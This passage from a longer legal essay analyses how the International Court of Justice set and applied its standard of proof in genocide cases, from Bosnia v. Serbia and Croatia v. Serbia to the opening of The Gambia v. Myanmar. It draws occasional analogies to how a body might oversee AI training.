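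The model plausibly explains the pattern, since the Court depends on states to accept its jurisdiction and comply with its judgments, but it does not necessarily justify the Court's caution. A standard that protects a government's reputation may do little to make the Court's findings more accurate, and it may deny the wronged state a remedy. It also gives little guidance in a case like *Oil Platforms*, where both governments had a reputation to protect and the Court would have to treat one more severely to be cautious towards the other.

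### The case for silence

Higgins thought that the Court had mainly wanted to preserve its freedom to evaluate evidence. That freedom is useful because the Court hears disputes about nationality papers as well as massacres, and could hardly use one standard for all of them. Farnelli defends this flexibility as a sensible use of the judicial function. Leaving the standard unstated may also help judges from different legal traditions to agree. Farnelli observes that scholars with a civil-law background seldom refer to a "standard of proof" and prefer to discuss the weight of the evidence. Judges who disagree about what "clear and convincing" means may still agree that the evidence is insufficient.

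But the Court can state its standard of proof and still be flexible. In 2022 it said that it was applying a lower standard to compensation. The claims commission for Eritrea and Ethiopia announced that it required "clear and convincing" evidence that damage had occurred and less rigorous proof of its amount. The Court can also state its standard and remain free to weigh evidence, because how it weighs evidence is a separate matter from the standard that evidence must meet.

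The argument from legal traditions is better, because a shared label might hide differences in how the judges understand it. But the word "insufficient" hides the same differences and gives the parties even less guidance. The Court's later agreement on "fully conclusive" evidence for genocide also suggests that judges from different traditions can settle on a formula when they want to.

A state that is unsure of the standard of proof still has to decide whether to sue, how much to spend on experts, and whether to reveal secret intelligence about a missile launch or a minefield. It may disclose too little and lose, with no right of appeal, or disclose too much and expose its sources for nothing. These risks are real but easy to exaggerate. Most states will submit their best evidence whatever the standard is, and announcing the standard could not have produced the missing fragments of the missile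 that hit the *Sea Isle City*.

The Court would also have to state its standard early enough for the parties to use it. Higgins asked the Court at least to identify the standard in its judgment, but that would have helped later litigants more than the United States, which had already presented its evidence. The Court could instead announce the standard before the hearings, or states could write it into the treaty under which they may later sue.

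## Bosnia v. Serbia (2007): "fully conclusive" evidence

In 2007, Higgins got part of what she had asked for. By then she was president of the Court, and its judgment in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia included a section on proof that explicitly stated the standard. But both sides had finished arguing nine months earlier.

Bosnia and Herzegovina sued in March 1993, during the war that followed the break-up of Yugoslavia. It accused the government in Belgrade of genocide against Bosnia's non-Serbs, especially its Muslims. Most of the alleged killers belonged to the army of Republika Srpska, a breakaway Bosnian Serb republic that received political, military and financial support from Belgrade. Bosnia therefore had to prove both that genocide had happened and that Serbia was responsible for it.

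### Paragraphs 208 to 210

Bosnia asked the judges to apply the balance of probabilities because it was alleging the breach of a treaty, not a crime. Serbia replied that a charge of exceptional gravity requires "a proper degree of certainty" and that the proofs should "leave no room for reasonable doubt". Serbia drew on two separate parts of *Corfu Channel* (1949), where the Court discussed certainty when it rejected the collusion charge and reasonable doubt when it inferred what Albania knew. The two passages can seem to require criminal proof for grave charges against states if they are combined.

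In paragraph 209 the ICJ answered that it had "long recognized" that charges of exceptional gravity "must be proved by evidence that is fully conclusive". The judges had to be "fully convinced" that Bosnia had clearly established its allegations of genocide, or of related acts such as conspiracy, incitement and complicity. They applied the same standard to attribution, which means proving that the killers' acts were acts of the state.

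The judges cited as authority only the remark in *Corfu Channel*, where the Court had written "conclusive" without "fully". They did not say whether "fully conclusive" evidence means proof beyond reasonable doubt, the phrase Serbia had proposed.

The sentence on attribution considerably widened the standard's scope. The Court's approach seems reasonable, because the accused was the state, and its link to the killers would disgrace it. One could argue, though, that the disgrace of genocide lies in the killing and the intent, and that who commanded the killers is an ordinary question of fact. The Court's approach also left Bosnia with a very demanding standard at every step. *Revisiting the Standard of Proof for Charges of Exceptional Gravity* argues that the Court allowed little flexibility in applying the standard, and may have departed from its earlier handling of grave charges.

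In paragraph 210, the Court required "proof at a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation" for the claims that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide and to punish those responsible. This seems to be a lower standard than "fully conclusive" evidence, since the judges would otherwise not have needed a separate paragraph, but they did not say how much lower. Letting a genocide happen is also a very serious charge, so the two standards can't differ by much.

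The judges did not use these formulas consistently. Elsewhere in the judgment they wrote of "overwhelming" evidence, being "fully persuaded", and "precise and incontrovertible evidence". They also rejected one claim because Bosnia had not established a fact "beyond any doubt", a stricter standard than criminal courts apply.

### Killings across Bosnia, intent at Srebrenica

Bosnia met this high standard in proving the killings. The Court found that Bosnian Serb forces had killed on a massive scale in particular areas and detention camps across the country, and that most of the victims were Muslims. It drew heavily on the findings of the ICTY, which it treated as highly persuasive. In one case the tribunal had found that Bosnian Serb forces killed at least 1,669 Muslim and Croat non-combatants in six municipalities. Serbia disputed some of the numbers and the killers' motives, but never denied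 that the killings had happened.

Intent was much harder to prove. Outside Srebrenica, the judges were not convinced that the killers had meant to destroy the Bosnian Muslims as a group, in whole or in part. No ICTY conviction for those killings had included a finding of such intent.

Bosnia also argued that the same methods recurring in camp after camp revealed a plan, even if no single massacre proved the intent. It pointed to six "strategic goals" that the president of the Bosnian Serb assembly had issued in May 1992, beginning with separation from the other two ethnic communities. The Court accepted, based on intercepted conversations, that Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, shared these goals with the Bosnian Serb leader, Radovan Karadžić. But the judges thought the Bosnian Serbs could have achieved the goals by driving people out, and expulsion, even by force, is not in itself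 genocide. A pattern of conduct would prove a genocidal plan only if it "could only point to the existence of such intent". The ICJ's only-reasonable-inference test goes back to this wording.

The Court's vice-president, Al-Khasawneh (2007), objected in *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh* that the majority had considered how the Bosnian Serbs could have reached their goals instead of what they actually did. He argued that wanting the Muslims gone did not by itself explain the mass murder. He was right that the killers may have wanted more than their published goals required. But massacres also frighten survivors into leaving, and under the majority's rule that explanation is enough to defeat the inference of genocidal intent. Al-Khasawneh said he accepted a high standard of proof and objected only to the Court's method, but on this point it is hard to reach his conclusion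 without also lowering the standard.

Expulsion alone could not explain the killings at Srebrenica, a UN "safe area" in eastern Bosnia that Bosnian Serb forces captured on 11 July 1995. The forces bused about 25,000 people, most of them women, children and the elderly, to Muslim-held territory. If they had only wanted to empty the enclave, they could have sent the men too. Instead they separated the men from their families and killed more than 7,000, without trying to distinguish soldiers from civilians. The ICTY reasoned that killing about a fifth of the community and expelling the rest would inevitably make it disappear, and concluded that some senior officers had intended this.

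The Court agreed that this was genocide and that the intent was not established before about 12 or 13 July. In March, Karadžić had ordered his forces to create a situation with "no hope of further survival or life" for the inhabitants. The judges did not think the order proved an intent to destroy them, because driving them out would have achieved the operation's purpose.

### Serbia's link to the killers

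A state is responsible for the acts of its organs, such as its army, and the Court treats a group as an organ if it depends completely on the state. A state is also responsible for the acts of people who follow its instructions or are under its "effective control". On this second ground, Bosnia had to show that Serbia gave instructions or exercised effective control in the particular operations in which the killings took place.

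Bosnia proved that Belgrade had close ties to the Bosnian Serb forces. Belgrade paid some of their officers, and in 1994 it handled the promotion of their commander, General Ratko Mladić. But the Court had no evidence that Serbia's army or political leaders took part in the Srebrenica massacres, and it noted that the Bosnian Serb leaders had differed with Belgrade over strategy. A Dutch war-documentation institute and the CIA had each published a study in 2002, and neither found evidence connecting Belgrade with the executions, though the Dutch institute concluded that Belgrade had known about the attack on the town in advance. The judges found that Bosnian Serb officers had decided on the killings without instructions from Belgrade. They held, by thirteen votes to two, that Serbia had not committed genocide.

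In 1999 the ICTY had used a looser test, which required only that Belgrade have "overall control" of the Bosnian Serb forces, and found that it did. The ICJ rejected this test because it stretched the link between a state's conduct and its responsibility "almost to breaking point". Al-Khasawneh preferred it for cases in which a state and its proxies share a criminal aim, since states could otherwise commit crimes through militias without answering for them. That danger is real, but his argument for holding Serbia responsible for genocide requires a shared aim of destroying the group, whereas the intercepts showed a shared aim of separating the communities and gaining territory.

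The Court's choice of test also made Bosnia's case harder to prove, because evidence of control over a particular operation usually lies in orders and minutes that the accused state holds.

The evidence about a paramilitary unit called the Scorpions was more finely balanced. Bosnia showed the Court a video of paramilitaries killing six Muslim prisoners at Trnovo in July 1995, and produced two intercepted messages that described the Scorpions as part of Serbia's interior ministry. The judges discounted the messages because Bosnian Serb police officials had sent them and neither was addressed to Belgrade. Al-Khasawneh saw no reason to doubt what an official had told his own superior, and *Declaration of Judge Bennouna* (Bennouna, 2007) also places the unit under Serbian control. Their argument seems stronger, but accepting it might not have changed much, because the ICTY had not clearly established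 that the Trnovo killings were part of the Srebrenica genocide.

A Belgrade television channel broadcast the video in 2005, and the Council of Ministers of Serbia and Montenegro then blamed the massacre on "an undemocratic regime of terror and death". Al-Khasawneh read this as an admission, because a state remains responsible for what its former government did. The Court called it a political statement, which seems the safer reading. The ministers had said the killers did not represent Serbia, and governments would be slower to condemn past crimes if judges treated every condemnation as an admission.

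### Complicity and what Belgrade knew

The charge of complicity came closer to succeeding. The Court had little doubt that the killers at Srebrenica had used resources from Belgrade, and the aid continued during the massacre. But an accomplice to genocide must at least know that the people it is helping intend to destroy the group. The judges held that Bosnia had not proved this knowledge, so they did not decide whether an accomplice must also share the intent.

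The judges' main reason was timing. The Bosnian Serb officers decided on the killings shortly before they began and carried them out mostly between 13 and 16 July. No evidence showed conclusively that Belgrade learned of the decision when the officers made it. The judges used the phrase "beyond any doubt", which may be loose drafting, in this part of the judgment, where the standard of proof mattered most.

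The vote was eleven to four. Judge Keith agreed with the majority that Serbia did not commit the genocide, but disagreed on complicity. In *Declaration of Judge Keith* (2007), he thought that an accomplice need only know of the killers' intent and that the evidence established Serbia's knowledge.

Al-Khasawneh set out some of that evidence. On 14 July, while the killings were under way, Milošević met the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, near Belgrade, and Mladić joined them. The American general Wesley Clark later testified at Milošević's trial that he had asked Milošević how he could have let Mladić kill all those people at Srebrenica. Clark said Milošević answered, "I warned him not to do this, but he didn't listen to me." Milošević denied saying it. Al-Khasawneh conceded that each item might be too weak alone, but thought together they clearly proved knowledge. Buergenthal had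 similarly complained in *Oil Platforms* that the Court took the evidence piece by piece.

Milošević's alleged answer is striking but vague. "This" could mean the killing of prisoners or the attack on the town, and someone can fear a massacre without knowing that the killers intend to destroy a group. Even so, it is hard to see why the majority did not discuss the remark when it rejected complicity, since it relied on the same remark a few pages later.

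### The duty to prevent

Article I of the Genocide Convention commits states to prevent genocide as well as punish it, and the Court held that prevention is a separate duty. A state must use all means reasonably available to it, but it does not have to succeed. How much it must do depends on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit genocide. That capacity depends on its distance from the events, its political and other links with those people, and what international law allows it to do. A state cannot excuse inaction by showing that its efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded.

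Under paragraph 431, the duty begins as soon as a state learns, or "should normally have learned", of a serious risk that genocide will be committed. From then on, if the state has means likely to deter the suspected planners, it must use them as far as circumstances permit. A government can't escape the duty by avoiding the information, because the test includes what it should have learned.

The same judgment therefore applied a strict test for guilt and a risk-based test for the duty to prevent genocide. To establish complicity, Bosnia had to prove that Serbia knew genocide was coming or under way, whereas failure to prevent required only that Serbia knew, or should have known, of a serious danger of genocide. The judges had to be highly certain of the facts each test required.

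The risk-based test led to a finding against Serbia over Srebrenica. No other party to the Convention had as much influence over the Bosnian Serbs, and the Court had ordered Belgrade in a 1993 interim ruling to do everything in its power to prevent genocide. Bildt had passed on his concerns in person, and the judges took Milošević's alleged warning to Mladić as a sign that he knew the dangers. They concluded that once the Bosnian Serb forces had decided to occupy the enclave, the authorities in Belgrade "could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk". Serbia said that it had been powerless, but did not show that it had taken any steps. The Court held by twelve votes to three that Serbia had breached the duty to prevent genocide, and by thirteen to two that it had disobeyed the interim order.

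The finding on punishment was easier. Serbia did not have to try the suspects itself, because the genocide had not happened on its territory, but it did have to cooperate with the ICTY, which had indicted Mladić. Newspapers had reported in 2006 that Serbia's foreign minister said the intelligence services knew where Mladić was living, and Serbia never disputed the reports. The Court found the breach "sufficiently established" by fourteen votes to one.

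A state's duty to prevent genocide begins with a risk, but the state breaches it only if genocide occurs. A government that knew of the danger and did nothing has not breached the duty if no genocide follows. The Court took this from a general rule that a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event when the event happens.

Because of this limit, Bosnia had to prove genocide by fully conclusive evidence before the judges would ask whether Serbia should have prevented it. They therefore never asked this about the camps of 1992, however obvious the danger may have been to Belgrade at the time. The Court said it was interpreting only this Convention, not every treaty with a duty to prevent something. If states copied the duty unchanged into an AI agreement, nobody could find a breach until after a catastrophe. They could avoid this by making it a breach to continue training once a serious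 risk is known.

Bosnia received no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide, because the judges were not sufficiently certain that Serbia could have averted it. By thirteen votes to two, they decided that the declaration of breach was remedy enough. They did not need that certainty to find a breach, but they needed it to award compensation. This is consistent, since compensation is for harm that the breach caused. But it means that a state that ignores the duty will owe no compensation unless somebody can prove what would have happened if it had acted.

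### The blacked-out minutes

Bosnia lost mainly on the question of what the leaders in Belgrade had ordered and what they knew. The best record of this was probably the wartime minutes of the Supreme Defence Council, Yugoslavia's highest political and military body. Belgrade gave the minutes to the ICTY in 2003 for Milošević's trial, and the tribunal let Belgrade keep parts of them secret on national security grounds. According to History News Network's *Court ruled for Serbia in genocide case without seeing full war archive*, the tribunal's judges and lawyers could read the censored pages. Lawyers quoted in memoria.cat's *Srebrenica, la vergonya d'Europa* said Belgrade's team openly wanted the cuts to protect Serbia's case at the ICJ.

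In December 2005, two months before the hearings, Bosnia asked the ICJ to order Serbia to produce documents. It soon narrowed the request to the documents' blacked-out sections. The Court declined "at this stage" but reserved the right to ask for them later. Bosnia asked again during the hearings. It also argued that Serbia's refusal to hand over the full text should reverse the burden of proof on some points, especially attribution.

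The Court did not order production or reverse the burden of proof. It observed that Bosnia already had extensive documentation, especially from the ICTY's records. It added that it had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that it might draw its own conclusions, but the judgment does not mention any. Sakib Softić, who represented Bosnia, recalled in the Institute for War and Peace Reporting article *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* that the Court replied that it had enough evidence to decide the case.

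The Statute may partly explain why the judges drew no adverse inference. Article 49 provides for formal note of a refusal only when the Court has requested the documents, and the Court never requested the minutes. The judges also had a precedent in *Corfu Channel*, where Britain withheld naval orders and the Court did not hold the refusal against it. A blacked-out page is also a poor basis for being fully convinced of genocide, since governments have many reasons for keeping military minutes secret.

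Al-Khasawneh called the Court's reasoning worse than its failure to act. He pointed out that Article 49 is about noting a refusal, but the majority had instead noted Bosnia's suggestion. He would have expected the Court to respond to the refusal either by shifting the burden of proof or by allowing inference more freely, as it had allowed in 1949 because Albania controlled its coast.

He was right about the main point. A court may reasonably decline more evidence when it is already persuaded, but not when it is about to find the evidence insufficient on matters the missing pages might cover. Shifting the burden would have gone too far, because Serbia would have had to prove that it did not direct a genocide. The Court could have ordered Serbia to produce the pages, and the judges could have read them in private, as the ICTY's judges did. Inspectors could treat an AI developer's confidential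 test results in the same way.

It is less clear that the minutes would have changed the outcome. IWPR's *New Light Shed on Belgrade Role in Bosnian War* (2007) reported that ICTY judges had said in a procedural ruling that the transcripts showed Milošević was complicit in genocide. This probably overstates the ruling. The judges had the minutes when they ruled in June 2004, as the website Peščanik notes, but they were deciding whether to acquit Milošević halfway through the trial. At that stage, judges ask only whether a court *could* convict on the prosecution's evidence. In another case, the ICTY let a genocide charge pass this stage in 2005 and acquitted the defendant of it a year later. Milošević died before the judges reached a verdict.

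### Whether another standard would have changed the result

On a balance of probabilities, Serbia would still have lost on prevention and punishment, and it would probably still have won on the main charge because the evidence before the Court on attribution pointed away from Belgrade. A looser test of control, or the full minutes, would have helped Bosnia more than a lower standard of proof. Amerasinghe (2008), in *The Bosnia Genocide Case*, declined to re-evaluate the evidence and noted that a sizeable majority of the judges had agreed with the Court's assessment. That majority lends some support to the finding on the main charge, decided by thirteen votes to two, but less to the finding on complicity, where the vote was closer.

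For the killings outside Srebrenica, a lower standard of proof would not have been enough to establish genocide if the Court had still required the pattern of conduct to point only to genocidal intent. Expulsion could also explain the pattern. If the Court had relaxed that rule too, it would have had to decide which explanation was more likely, and the strategic goals fitted expulsion better. But the ICTY's acquittals would have counted for less, because an acquittal shows only that the tribunal's judges had a reasonable doubt. Bosnia would probably still have lost on this point, though more narrowly.

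Complicity is the charge on which the standard of proof could have decided the result. Four of the fifteen judges supported it, so four more would have made a majority. The continuing aid, Mladić's meeting with Milošević during the killings and Clark's testimony might have persuaded those four that Belgrade more likely than not knew what was happening. Bosnia would still have needed to show that Belgrade also knew of the killers' intent and kept supplying aid after learning of it, all within about four days. On that evidence, the Court could have ruled either way under a balance of probabilities.

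## Croatia v. Serbia (2015) and the use of a criminal tribunal's findings

Eight years later, the Court applied the same standard of proof to two more accusations of genocide from the break-up of Yugoslavia, and rejected both. After Croatia declared independence in 1991, the Yugoslav army and local Serb forces captured large areas of the country, killed Croat civilians and drove others out. In August 1995, Croatia recaptured the Krajina region in an offensive called Operation Storm. Serbia estimated that 180,000 to 220,000 Serbs fled.

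Croatia sued in 1999, accusing Serbia of genocide against the Croats. In 2010 Serbia filed a counter-claim accusing Croatia of genocide against the Krajina Serbs. The International Court of Justice (2015), in *Application of Genocide Convention*, rejected Croatia's claim by fifteen votes to two and Serbia's counter-claim unanimously. The judges split eleven to six on whether they could consider events before 27 April 1992, when the Yugoslav state that Serbia continued was founded.

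Both governments accepted the "fully conclusive" standard from 2007. The Court quoted it, observed that the new allegations were similar, and applied it to both the claim and the counter-claim. The Court therefore confirmed the standard without considering any argument for a lower one. Croatia instead challenged the rule for inferring genocidal intent.

### The wording of the inference test

The 2007 test required that a pattern of conduct "could only point to" genocidal intent. Taken literally, this was almost impossible to meet, because a defence lawyer can nearly always think of another explanation. Late in the hearings, Croatia called the test excessively restrictive and asked the Court to reconsider it. Croatia preferred the wording of a 2012 ICTY trial judgment against Zdravko Tolimir, a Bosnian Serb general. Under that wording, judges could infer genocidal intent from all the evidence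 taken together if no other inference was reasonable. Serbia replied that the two tests were equally strict.

The Court agreed with Serbia that the tests were the same but adopted the wording Croatia wanted. In paragraph 148, it explained that reasonableness had been implicit in its 2007 judgment, since otherwise no court could reach a conclusion by inference. The Court held that it is "necessary and sufficient" for genocidal intent to be "the only inference that could reasonably be drawn" from the acts. In his separate opinion, Gaja (2015) read the new wording as a slight difference that was not meant to change the standard.

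That is a fair account of the 2007 case, where the competing explanation, expulsion, was reasonable. But the new wording still helps a state that alleges genocide, because it rules out far-fetched alternatives. The word "sufficient" also means that a state that passes the test does not have to produce a written plan as well. The Court did not explain how plausible an alternative must be to count as reasonable, and the judges in the Rohingya case later disagreed about this.

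The phrase predates both judgments. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* (2015) quotes it from a 2004 ICTY appeal judgment, which held that genocidal intent must be "the only reasonable inference available on the evidence". In a criminal trial, this rule follows from the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt, because a second reasonable explanation of the evidence leaves a reasonable doubt. The ICJ therefore took its test from criminal trials, in which the defendant could be imprisoned.

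### Killing in order to expel

The judges were "fully convinced" that the Yugoslav army and Serb forces had killed Croats and seriously harmed others in six regions of Croatia. Between 1.7 and 1.8 million Croats lived there, slightly less than half of the country's ethnic Croats, so they were a substantial part of the group. To prove an intent to destroy them, Croatia listed seventeen factors, including hate speech and the destruction of churches. The Court gave the most weight to the factors concerning the scale of the attacks, the targeting of Croats, and casualties and damage far beyond what military necessity justified.

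The Court agreed with Croatia that the attacks formed a pattern. From August 1991, the attacking forces typically surrounded a village, shelled it for several days and demanded that the inhabitants hand over their weapons. Paramilitaries then entered, and killing, burning and looting often followed. Finally, the forces expelled the remaining Croats.

The Court thought this pattern was meant to make the Croats leave. The ICTY had found that Serb leaders wanted an ethnically Serb territory and attacked Croat villages to empty them. Between 80,000 and 100,000 people fled Krajina in a year. The forces had also passed up opportunities to kill. After the siege of the town of Vukovar, they evacuated many Croat civilians and sent groups of captured fighters to a prison in Serbia. Croatia claimed about 12,500 deaths, which the Court considered small relative to the population under attack. Keith (2015),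 in *Separate opinion of Judge Keith*, calculated that even Croatia's figures came to less than one per cent.

That percentage depends on how the targeted population is defined. Croatia defined it as all the Croats in the six regions, which made it easy to show that they were a substantial part of the group but made the share killed look tiny. By Croatia's figures, the shelling of Vukovar probably killed 1,100 to 1,700 of the 21,500 Croats there, or roughly five to eight per cent. A claim confined to Vukovar would therefore have shown a higher percentage, but Croatia would have had to prove that the Croats of one town were a substantial part of the group, and the evacuations would still have counted against it.

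An intent to expel people explains this evidence better than an intent to destroy them, so Croatia would probably have lost on a balance of probabilities too. But the Court overstated its conclusion. It held that genocidal intent was not the only reasonable inference, then added that the acts "were not committed with the specific intent" of genocide. A failure to prove intent does not establish its absence, and people who want to empty a region may also want to destroy those who live there. The Court itself accepted that expulsion alongside killings can be a sign of genocidal intent.

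In Croatia's most striking document, a report from October 1991, a Yugoslav army security officer wrote that the troops of Arkan, a Serb paramilitary leader, were "committing uncontrolled genocide" around Vukovar. The Court noted that the officer gave no reasons for using the word. Judge Keith quoted the rest of the passage, in which the officer complained that the troops were out of the army's control and were robbing Serbs as well as Croats, and predicted that the armed forces would eventually have to fight them. The full passage makes the report poor evidence of what the leaders in Belgrade intended, though it is better evidence of what they knew, because an assistant defence minister was told of it. But the judges did not consider whether Serbia should have prevented anything, since they had found no genocide.

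Serbia's counter-claim failed for much the same reason. The judges were fully convinced that Croatian forces had killed Serbs during and after Operation Storm, but Serbia did not prove intent. It relied mainly on a nearly verbatim transcript of a meeting on the island of Brioni, days before the offensive, where President Franjo Tudjman told his generals to inflict such blows that the Serbs "will to all practical purposes disappear". The Court pointed to his next words, that any areas not taken at once must capitulate within a few days, and concluded that he was describing a military objective. In its view, the transcript showed at most that Croatia's leaders expected Serb civilians to flee and were pleased about it.

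### How the Court ranked the ICTY's material

In both Yugoslav cases, the Court relied heavily on material from the ICTY and gave most weight to what the tribunal had tested most thoroughly. It treated trial judges' findings of fact as "highly persuasive" unless overturned on appeal, and gave "due weight" to the conclusions they drew from those facts, for example about a defendant's intent. In those trials, defence lawyers could cross-examine the witnesses, and the judges applied the criminal standard of proof.

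The evidence the parties collected themselves was often much worse. Some of Croatia's witness statements were unsigned police records, apparently in the officers' own words. Croatia admitted that its own courts would not accept such records as evidence. The ICJ gave unsigned statements no weight unless the witness had later confirmed them, for instance by testifying at the ICTY. Serbia put forward eight witnesses about Operation Storm, and Croatia chose not to cross-examine any of them.

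Where the ICTY had made no findings, the Court could establish much less. The tribunal had not dealt with attacks on the columns of Serb refugees, so the judges relied on a UN rapporteur's report and a few eyewitnesses. They called Serbia's evidence "not entirely conclusive" and could not determine how many people had died, but they still found that Croatian forces had carried out some of the attacks and that refugees had been killed. This is consistent with the "fully conclusive" standard if the judges doubted only the scale of the killings, but they did not make that clear.

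An ICTY case against Croatian generals shows how the Court treated appeal judgments. In 2011 trial judges convicted Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač of crimes including murder and deportation, mainly because they found that Croatian forces had shelled four Krajina towns indiscriminately. They had treated any shell that landed more than 200 metres from an identifiable military target as evidence of an indiscriminate attack. In 2012 the appeals judges rejected this 200-metre rule and acquitted both men by three votes to two. Serbia pointed out that the three trial judges and the two dissenters on appeal were a majority of the eight judges who had considered the shelling. The ICJ replied that appeal judgments are final at the ICTY, and that it would depart from the appeals judges' view of such a matter only in exceptional circumstances.

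Deferring to the appeals judges is sensible for a court that cannot rehear the witnesses, although a split of five to three is not much reason for confidence about the facts. The ICJ still accepted other findings from the trial judgment as highly persuasive, including that Croatian soldiers and police murdered individual Serbs, 23 of them in Knin. This was right, because the acquittal of two generals is no reason to doubt that other men committed murder. But the appeals judges had no need to review these findings, so they are less secure than if they had been upheld on appeal.

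The Court also cited an ICTY judgment based on a guilty plea by Milan Babić, a leader of the Krajina Serbs. The ICTY had found a plan to remove most non-Serbs from about a third of Croatia. The Court did not discuss how a plea compares with a contested trial. A plea is credible because it is an admission against the defendant's own interest. But a defendant who admits to persecution has good reason to describe the plan as expulsion rather than extermination, and no trial tests that description. Babić's plea was therefore better evidence that Serb leaders wanted expulsion than that they wanted nothing worse. The Court did not depend on the plea, because the contested trial of another Krajina leader, Milan Martić, had produced a similar finding.

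The Court generally gave indictments no weight, since they contain only the prosecutor's accusations. In 2007 it had also given no weight to the ICTY's ruling, halfway through Milošević's trial, that there was "sufficient evidence" of genocide in seven Bosnian municipalities. Cançado Trindade criticised this, but the Court was right, because a ruling that a court could convict cannot fully convince anyone that genocide happened.

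### Missing charges and acquittals

The Court gave some weight to the fact that the ICTY's prosecutor never charged anyone with genocide against the Croats. Croatia objected that prosecutors have discretion and may omit a charge for many reasons. The judges answered that the omission was not decisive but mattered more here because the defendants included very senior leaders. They also noted that the prosecutor had charged Milošević with genocide in Bosnia but not in Croatia.

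Ignoring charges but counting their absence has some logic, even if it seems inconsistent, because a prosecutor needs much less evidence to bring a charge than to win a conviction. A charge therefore proves little, but its absence may mean that the evidence did not meet even that low standard. This reasoning works only if the prosecutor left out the charge for lack of evidence. Gaja pointed out that prosecutors sometimes leave out genocide because crimes against humanity partly overlap with it and are generally easier to prove. Croatia could not rely on crimes against humanity instead, because the ICJ had jurisdiction only under the Genocide Convention. The comparison with Bosnia is a better argument, because the prosecutor was willing to charge Milošević with genocide there. It suggests that the evidence about Croatia was weaker, but does not show by how much.

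The ICTY's prosecutor charged nobody with genocide in Croatia, so the tribunal's judges never had to decide whether anyone had committed it there. Keith argued that the tribunal's findings therefore could not generally help Croatia to prove genocidal intent. For the same reason, the Court should have been more cautious about using them against Croatia. In Martić's case, the judges found beyond reasonable doubt that the common purpose was to displace the non-Serbs. This is strong evidence of that purpose, but it does not settle whether some of those involved also intended to destroy the Croats, because nobody had asked the judges to decide that.

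A state can be responsible for genocide even if none of its officials has been convicted. The Court accepted in principle that Croatia could be responsible even though the ICTY had convicted no senior Croatian of anything in connection with Operation Storm. Gaja explained that the conduct of many officials together may reveal a government's policy, even if nobody can prove what any one of them intended. The ICTY's appeals judges had endorsed a finding that Bosnian Serb forces committed genocide at Srebrenica, although the trial judges had not attributed genocidal intent to any particular officer on the army's main staff. Criminal judges also resolve doubts about the definition of a crime in the defendant's favour, and there is no similar reason to favour a state.

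In practice, the ICJ gave the generals' acquittal great weight. The appeals judges had found that the prosecution failed to prove indiscriminate shelling, and the ICJ then said that it could not find that any had occurred. It noted that Serbia had no evidence that would "incontrovertibly show" an intent to shell civilian areas. Whether this reasoning was a mistake, and how serious a one, depends on how close the ICJ's standard of proof is to the criminal one.

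### State responsibility and the criminal standard

Gaja thought the two standards were the same in substance. He quoted a speech that Higgins gave at the United Nations in November 2007. Some observers had wondered whether the formula in the Bosnian case was higher or lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and Higgins said it was "simply a comparable standard" in language better suited to a civil case. Her speech is the clearest answer to a question the judges had left open eight months earlier, though it lacks the authority of a judgment. If Higgins was right, the Court could reasonably rely on the acquittals. A doubt that prevents a criminal conviction will usually also prevent the ICJ from being fully convinced, if both courts are considering the same fact and the same evidence.

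Gaja was less sure that the ICJ should have such a standard. He found it "difficult to explain" why a state's responsibility should be harder to establish when the wrong is more serious. In 2003, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission had refused to apply a criminal standard to claims involving potentially criminal conduct, because it was not judging individuals. Gaja still voted with the majority on both claims. He conceded that a different approach to state responsibility might not make a very substantial difference, though it might give states more opportunity to bring genocide claims.

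Cançado Trindade, who had served on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, voted to uphold Croatia's claim. He argued that a strict standard makes sense when a defendant may go to prison, but not when a court can only declare a breach and award compensation. For states, he wrote, "a simple balance of evidence would be appropriate". He warned that genocide would otherwise become almost impossible to establish and the Convention would have almost no practical effect.

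Cançado Trindade relied mainly on human rights courts, which judge states, as the ICJ does. In a 1988 case about a disappearance in Honduras, the Inter-American Court relied on circumstantial evidence and held that a state cannot defend itself by pointing to a lack of evidence that only the state could supply. The European Court of Human Rights requires proof "beyond reasonable doubt" but applies this standard less strictly than criminal courts do. When only the authorities know what happened, it expects them to provide a convincing explanation. Croatia had similarly argued to the ICJ that Serbia should have to explain events in territory that Serbia controlled. The ICJ refused to reverse the burden of proof and noted that Serbia had already handed over about 200 documents.

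The human rights cases support a lower standard better than the criminal cases that Cançado Trindade also cited. Criminal judges can infer genocidal intent from evidence such as the scale of the killing and the language of the killers, but the ICTY still required it to be the only reasonable inference. Even the human rights cases would not have helped Croatia much. They mostly make it easier to prove what happened and who did it when a state hides the evidence. Croatia had already proved the killings, and its difficulty was that so much of the evidence about their purpose pointed to expulsion. The warning that genocide would become almost impossible to establish also looks too pessimistic after the judgment against Myanmar, where the Court's evidence included UN fact-finding reports.

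If the ICJ adopted the balance of probabilities as its standard, it would have to change how it uses the ICTY's work. Convictions would be as useful as before, because a fact proved beyond reasonable doubt is also more likely than not. Acquittals would lose most of their value, because an allegation that is 80 per cent likely to be true should fail in a criminal court but succeed under the lower standard. The ruling halfway through Milošević's trial would still prove little, since its test was lower than both standards.

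A borrowed finding therefore reflects the standard of proof that its source applied. A body that decides whether to halt AI training will probably borrow findings too, from national courts, regulators and the developers' own tests. Suppose a criminal court acquits a developer of concealing that its system can help make biological weapons. The acquittal may mean only that there was reasonable doubt about whether the system had this ability or whether the developer concealed it. Inspectors who have to act on a serious risk could not treat the acquittal as evidence that the system is safe.

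## The Gambia v. Myanmar: the campaign to relax the test for intent

Bosnia and Croatia had both failed to prove that a state committed genocide. Several governments tried to influence how the Court would judge intent in the next such case, which concerned the Rohingya of Rakhine State, in western Myanmar. In October 2016 Myanmar's forces began what they called "clearance operations" in Rohingya villages. The operations resumed on a larger scale in August 2017, and a campaign of massacres, rape and arson drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh, according to Human Rights Watch's *Myanmar Critical Hearings in Rohingya Genocide Case* (2026). Myanmar maintained that it was fighting terrorism after attacks by Rohingya militants.

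The Gambia sued Myanmar on 11 November 2019 with the backing of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, an association of mostly Muslim states. The violence had not directly affected The Gambia, but any party to the Genocide Convention may sue another for breaking it. Bosnia had used a criminal tribunal's findings about Srebrenica in its own case. The Gambia could not do the same, so it relied heavily on the reports of a UN fact-finding mission with which Myanmar had refused to cooperate.

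### Arguing about a treaty without joining the case

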